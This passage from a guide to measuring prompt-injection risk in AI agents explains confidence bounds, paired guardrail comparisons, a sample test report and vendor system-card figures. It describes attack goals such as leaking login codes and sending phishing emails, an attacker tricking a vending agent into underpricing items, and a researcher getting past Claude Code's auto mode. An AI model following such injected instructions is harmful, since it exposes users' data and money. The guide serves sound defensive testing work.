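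CAISI also argues for reporting each attacker goal separately. Besides the harmless email and the ransom attack, its 57% average covered running a malicious program, leaking a two-factor login code and sending personalised phishing emails. CAISI considers the malicious program a disproportionate risk because it had a high success rate and could enable many other attacks. Repeated tries changed the rates for individual goals by different amounts, so the ranking of goals can depend on how many tries the attacker gets.

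A few goals that matter little can also account for most of an average success rate. Ying and colleagues gave their attacker 35 goals. Three only required the agent to print a chosen piece of text, and the model judge counted full success in 35.7% of those runs. The other 32 required an action, such as transferring money, and the judge counted full success in 2.5%. The printing goals made up less than 9% of the runs but, by these percentages, more than half of the successes, so the overall rate of 5.3% is about twice the rate for actions.

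Splitting the results means each rate is based on fewer runs. *Confidently Wrong* measures how serious a detector's misses are, but reports no estimate when there are fewer than ten misses. The shop could report raw counts for rare harms instead of percentages.

### How many independent observations a test contains

A confidence interval shows how far chance could plausibly have moved a result. If Anthropic's 8,000 tries against Opus 5 were independent, the 95% interval around 0.56% would run from about 0.4% to 0.75%. That range is too narrow because the tries come from only 40 scenarios.

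If each scenario either always broke or never did, the other 199 tries would add no information after the first. Real scenarios are less extreme, but tries in the same scenario share a user task, an attacker's goal, an environment and often much of the attack text. So another try at a scenario that has already failed 150 times is weak evidence about scenarios nobody has tested.

Counting scenarios instead of attempts gives 13 broken out of 40, or 33%, with an interval from about 20% to 48%. This rate estimates the chance that a scenario breaks within 200 tries. To get an interval for the attempt-level rate, testers can use the bootstrap. They draw 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats and keeping all 200 tries for each, and recalculate the rate. They do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

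Scenarios can overlap too. AgentDojo's original 629 cases combine 97 user tasks with only 27 attacker goals, so one unusually easy goal affects many cases. A tester who wants to know how the agent would handle new goals has closer to 27 independent observations than 629.

How wide the interval should be also depends on whether it describes performance on a fixed set of test items or on the wider population of similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. According to NIST's summary of the work, estimates for the wider population need wider intervals because they must allow for which items happened to be in the test. Two models may therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without a clear difference in the wider population.

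If the shop wants to know whether an update made its 200 standard attacks more successful, it needs to test only those attacks, and running each one more times gives a more precise answer. If it wants to estimate the risk from future customers, repeating the same attacks improves the estimate only up to a point, after which the shop needs more scenarios.

### When no attack succeeds

A result of zero still leaves room for a real risk. Suppose a fraction *a* of all scenarios like those tested would break. The chance that n independently chosen scenarios all hold is (1 − a)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *a* at which this chance falls to 5%:

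(1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05, so a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with safeguards on. The upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten tries is therefore 3 ÷ 129, or about 2.3%.

Counting all 1,290 tries instead gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate per try, but this is valid only if the tries are independent. Suppose attacks succeed on every try in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate per try is then 2%, almost nine times that bound, yet a random sample of 129 scenarios would include none of the vulnerable ones, and so show no successful attacks, about 7% of the time.

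Other methods give slightly different bounds, so a report should name the one it used. For zero successes in 144 AgentDojo cases, *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports an upper limit of 2.60% from a Wilson interval, while the rule of three would give 2.1%. The Wilson limit is higher partly because the interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one.

Either bound covers only scenarios and attackers like those tested. Chang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna in 40 original AgentDojo cases, which gives an upper bound of about 7%, yet the rate in the rewritten cases was 17.5%. The bound was calculated correctly, but the rewritten cases came from a different population. A stronger attacker also changes the population, and more runs with the old attacker can't show how much the success rate would change.

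### Comparing two guardrails

Running two guardrails on the same scenarios lets testers compare the outcomes scenario by scenario. If each guardrail faced its own random sample, one might look better only because it got scenarios that were easier to defend.

Suppose the shop runs 200 scenarios once with guardrail A and once with guardrail B. Attacks succeed in 30 with A and 20 with B, or 15% and 10%. The separate confidence intervals are about 11% to 21% and 7% to 15%. They overlap, so a reader might conclude that the test can't tell the guardrails apart. The paired results could look like this:

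| | B held | B broke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A held | 168 | 2 | 170 |
| A broke | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The 186 scenarios in which both guardrails held or both broke don't favour either one. Of the other 14, B alone held in 12 and A alone in two. If the guardrails were equally good, each of the 14 would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, and the result is fairly strong evidence for B.

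The same totals can also be weak evidence. If A and B never broke in the same scenario, B would have done better in 30 scenarios and A in 20. Equally good guardrails would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a report that gives only 15% and 10%, so testers need to keep the outcome of every scenario.

Nguyen and colleagues replayed 90 attacks on GPT-4o-mini in both Claude Code and Codex CLI, then compared the results with the paired test. The attacks succeeded 22.2% of the time in Claude Code and 17.8% in Codex, but the p-value was 0.52, meaning that two equally vulnerable harnesses would differ by at least that much about half the time.

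If the shop runs several tries per scenario, it can subtract one guardrail's success rate from the other's in each scenario, then average the differences. Each scenario then counts as one observation, however many tries it contains. The same method works with an adaptive attacker who gets a fresh budget of the same size against each guardrail, because the scenarios still match even if the attacks differ.

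## Reporting the results and judging a published figure

Most people who rely on a test never see its logs. A manager deciding whether to launch the shop's assistant gets a page or two, and a customer comparing vendors may get a single percentage. The report has to include enough detail for them to work out what the percentage measures.

### What a report has to state

Recommendations on reporting are scattered across several publications. Some of the items below are explicit advice, and others follow from experimental results.

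- The system, meaning the model version, harness, tools, permissions and test date. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in other harnesses, most of them failed, so the model's name isn't enough.
- The injection surfaces, with a rate for each. Sakib and colleagues found that models changed rank when the same text moved from tool results to tool descriptions.
- The guardrail settings, preferably with results for on and off, as Anthropic gives for its adaptive tests.
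- The scenarios: how many, with what goals, who wrote them, and whether the people who tuned the guardrails had seen them. Chouldechova and colleagues count the goals as part of the estimand, and CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes testing on held-out tasks.
- The attacker's knowledge, practice and number of live tries. CAISI and Nasr and colleagues both call for attacks adapted to the system under test.
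- The rule for success and the judge's error rates on this particular system, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.
- The attempt-level and scenario-level rates, with raw counts and bounds. CAISI argues for repeated tries wherever a real attacker could make them, and Lee and colleagues for intervals that include the judge's uncertainty.
- A separate result for each harm, also on CAISI's advice.
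- The number of different techniques that worked, which *AutoPI* recommends reporting beside the success rate.
- Benign utility, which Debenedetti and colleagues built into AgentDojo from the start.

### A completed report

Here is how the shop's report on its support assistant might look. Every figure in it is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant release 3.2 on the vendor's October model version, in the production harness, with test copies of the ticketing, email and payment systems |
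| Surfaces | Ticket subject, body and attachments; closed tickets that a search returns |
| Guardrails | Ticket filter on (it does not read attachments); standing instruction on; support staff deciding on refunds above $100 as they normally would |
| Scenarios | 500, written from past tickets; new to the guardrail engineers |
| Main attacker | An adaptive program playing a customer: no practice, ten tickets per scenario, sees only the assistant's replies, sends all ten even after a success |
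| Scoring | Programs check refunds and sent emails. A model judges whether replies misstate the policy, and people read every reply it flags. It missed 4 of 50 misstatements in a labelled sample |
| Techniques | 5 of the 12 that the program tried worked at least once |
| Second attacker | Knows the full design, with 500 practice tries and 200 tickets per scenario; broke 22 of the 40 scenarios it attempted |
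| Harm without an attack | 2 of 100 clean runs misstated the policy; no other harm occurred |
| Usefulness | 412 of 500 legitimate tasks completed; 440 of 500 with the guardrails off |

The results below are for the main attacker. The bounds are one-sided 95% limits on the share of scenarios that would break. Each scenario counts once, however many tickets it involved.

| Harm | Tickets that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Upper bound | Limit set beforehand | Verdict |
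|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking another customer's data | 0 of 1,500 | 0 of 150 | 2.0% | 2% | Pass |
| Emailing a fraudulent link | 5 of 1,500 | 2 of 150 | 4.1% | 2% | Fail |
| Paying a forbidden refund | 9 of 1,000 | 4 of 100 | 8.9% | 10% | Pass |
| Misstating the policy | 31 of 1,000 | 11 of 100 | 17.5% | 20% | Pass |

The report gives no overall rate. Pooling the scenarios would give 17 of 500, or 3.4%, but 11 of those 17 are misstatements of the policy, the mildest harm on the list.

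The fraudulent-link test fails even though attacks succeeded in only 1.3% of its scenarios, because the limit applies to the upper bound. With 150 scenarios, one successful attack pushes that bound past 2%. The shop therefore has to choose its limits before it decides how many scenarios to write.

### The Gray Swan comparison

The most widely comparable figures that vendors publish come from a benchmark that Gray Swan, a security company, built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. It succeeds the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use, and all are aimed at harm that is hard to undo, such as deleting data or moving money.

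In Anthropic's July 2026 card, the attack success rates within 15 tries were 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a tenfold difference. With one try, the rates were 0.2% and 3.1%, a roughly fifteenfold difference, though the ratio could be anywhere from 12 to 21 because the 0.2% is rounded. A claim that one model is "ten times safer" should therefore include the number of tries.

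Anthropic states three limits on the comparison. It selected attacks that transferred well between models, tested Claude without additional safeguards, and tested other companies' models through their public endpoints, which may have their own safeguards.

The last two probably don't explain Claude's lead. If the other models had extra protection, the comparison put Claude at a disadvantage, and the gap between the bare models could be wider than the one reported. But the last two do make it hard to say what the gap would be between two finished products.

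The selection of attacks is a more serious problem for a buyer. Attacks that beat many models exploit weaknesses that those models share. A model with an unusual weakness would look good on a set of these attacks, but an attacker who practised on that model might find the weakness quickly.

The number of scenarios is also small. If the 2.0% is an average over the 28 scenarios, it could come from one scenario that breaks 56% of the time and 27 that never break, or from a 2% risk in each of the 28. These two patterns call for different fixes.

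A few weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results on the same benchmark of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra within 15 tries and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card. OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks from two rounds of competition, compared with Anthropic's 1,130, and Astra ran with safeguards on. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore come from different sets of attacks, run under different settings.

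Sol's rate on Anthropic's set is a sound basis for estimating Astra's only if the change of attacks affected Sol and Astra in the same proportion, and neither card gives a reason to think it did. Under that assumption, Astra's rate would be about 6.3%, since it was 31% of Sol's on OpenAI's set and Sol's was 20.0% on Anthropic's.

### What the system cards disclose

OpenAI's internal tests produce yet another picture of the same models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the average success rates of indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models. Gray Swan's benchmark, as Anthropic ran it, reverses their order:

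| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, per try | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The rates in the first column differ by less than one percentage point, so their order may mean little. But a buyer who chose Luna for its low rate in that column would have picked the weakest of the three on the other test. The buyer might also have seen a figure of about 0.05% for Sol, but that figure covers only direct attacks.

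From Sol to Astra, the success rate of indirect attacks fell 18-fold on OpenAI's own tests, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but only about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two measures count tries differently, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses to train its models to resist injection. That may be why the results differ so much, since a model could well improve most against the kind of attacker it trained with.

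Against the reporting list, the two companies' cards compare like this:

| | Claude Opus 5 card, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | Separate rates for coding, computer use and browsing | One average for all indirect attacks |
| Guardrails | On and off in the adaptive tests; off for Gray Swan's benchmark | On for Gray Swan's benchmark; no details for the internal tests |
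| Scenarios | 40, 14, 129 and 28 | 1,810 attacks, but no count of scenarios |
| Attacker's tries | 200, 200, 10 and 15 | 15 on Gray Swan's benchmark; no budget for the internal attacker |
| Rates | Attempts and scenarios in the adaptive tests | Attempts internally; chance of success within 1, 10 or 15 tries on the benchmark |
| Judge | A program in the browser test; no details elsewhere | No details |
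| Error bounds | None | None |
| Results by harm | None | None |
| Legitimate tasks completed | None | None |

Anthropic discloses much more. Its card also describes what the attacking program practised on. Without that description, readers could easily misread the coding and computer-use results. Neither card has the last three items, which a company would need to decide whether a guardrail is worth using.

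OpenAI does break results down by type of harm in a related test of accidental damage in office software. Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes was 3.4%, with rates of 6.8% for unauthorised transactions, 4.3% for data leaks and zero for destructive actions. The same breakdown for injections would be more useful than the 0.21% figure.

Disclosure has improved unevenly. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not separate results by surface and that Google had given no absolute rates for Gemini 3. Google DeepMind later reported a figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash and included the budget of 150 tries.

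VentureBeat also quoted rates from an Anthropic card of February 2026. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's computer-use test had 14 scenarios in July, so the 21.5-point gap is probably a difference of only three scenarios.

A summary can state a result more strongly than the document behind it. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement for its September model, describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". In the system card, Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 performed "similarly or better" on every injection test reported there. It also cautions that the model is in some respect more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. A buyer should rely on the card's wording rather than the announcement's.

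Model names can mislead too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. One name can also cover several versions. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. If a report gives only a model's name, readers can't tell whether it shares an underlying model with another product or which version was tested.

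### A zero and a contrary result

In Anthropic's 129-scenario browser test, no attack on Opus 5 got past auto mode. The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, though the article notes that this result holds only with auto mode on.

According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, security researcher Johann Rehberger later got a targeted multi-step attack past auto mode in 60% to 80% of a few small-sample runs.

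Both results can be true. Anthropic tested browsing in Claude Cowork, while Rehberger attacked Claude Code, a coding agent. Both involved Opus 5 and a safeguard with the same name, but the tools, the surface and the actions available to an attacker differed.

The two percentages also measure different things. Anthropic's zero is an estimate of the share of scenarios of a certain kind in which professional red-teamers would succeed. Rehberger's figure is an estimate of how reliably one attack works after a skilled person has designed it. Suppose one attack design in 1,000 gets past a guardrail, and does so 70% of the time. A test of 129 randomly chosen designs would have about an 88% chance (0.999¹²⁹) of including no such design. An attacker who finds one can keep using it at that 70% success rate.

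Neither number is very precise. By the rule of three, Anthropic's zero is compatible with up to 2.3% of similar scenarios breaking. Rehberger ran three variants five times each, and three successes in five tries give a 95% interval of about 15% to 95%. He calls the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. His sample is still large enough to prove the weakness exists.

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him the feature was working as designed. In his paraphrase of the reply, auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. Anthropic had not commented publicly when The Next Web published its article.

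That position is consistent with the zero in the system card, but a reader who saw only the zero would not guess it. A company that uses auto mode should accept Anthropic's position and add a stronger safeguard. Rehberger recommends running coding agents in a sandbox, where the operating system isolates the agent and controls its network access.

### Limits, failures and retests

The shop should set its limits before the test because almost any result looks tolerable afterwards. A team that wants to launch could easily persuade itself that an upper bound of 4.1% for fraudulent links is close enough to 2%. OpenAI similarly requires its new models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, though that test addresses a different risk.

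Limits should also differ by harm, since a single limit could let through the rare but very damaging attacks that CAISI warns about. None of these publications proposes numerical limits, so the shop has to set them based on the losses it can accept.

Suppose that 50 dishonest customers a year each send ten tickets, all seeking the same harm. If 10% of these customers get an improper refund averaging $80, the shop loses about $400 a year, which it can afford. If 2% of them obtain another customer's data, the shop has one leak a year, which is probably unacceptable. Although the assistant passed the data-leak test, the result can't rule out a leak rate of nearly 2%.

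To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the shop would need to run about 3,000 scenarios without a single successful attack. For the worst harms, it makes more sense to remove the possibility than to test more. If the assistant can't open other customers' tickets while it drafts an email, an injection can't make it copy from them, whatever the model does.

The same approach applies to the failed test for fraudulent links. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any outgoing email that links to any site other than the shop's. This is a better fix than adding the five successful tickets to the filter's list of known attacks, which would only tune the filter to those five. Until the code is in place, the assistant can draft emails for employees to send.

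TechRepublic recommends controls of this kind, including checking every tool call against the authenticated user's permissions and requiring human approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations. It also describes a case much like the shop's, in which GPT-Red got an autonomous vending agent in an OpenAI office to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. A minimum price and a check on who owns the order would have blocked both actions, even if the model was fully deceived.

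After the fix, the shop has to repeat the clean runs and the tests for every harm, and replace the link scenarios its engineers have now studied.

Later changes can make the results out of date as well:

- A new model version calls for the full adaptive test, and so can a change of settings. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of tries with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. In the browser test the effect ran the other way, with 31.5% succeeding with thinking and 17.8% without. A developer who turned thinking off to save money could not have guessed the direction.
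- A new tool or data source calls for new scenarios, since it may add a surface, a harm or both. TechRepublic advises testing connectors, uploads, retrieval systems and browsing tools as well as the model.
- A change to the standing instructions can matter as much as a change of model. In OpenAI's office-software test, adding a policy on when to ask for confirmation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate of data leaks barely moved, from 4.3% to 4.5%. For a small edit, the shop can start with its fixed set of attacks and some clean runs, and repeat the full test if either result shifts.
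- A change to a guardrail calls for the full test even if the vendor made it. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code in mid-August 2026, so a company could have ended up with a different approval process without choosing one.

A newly published attack is a reason to test again even when the deployment hasn't changed. The shop can try the attack on a copy of the assistant the same week, and if it works, the earlier passing result for that harm is no longer valid.
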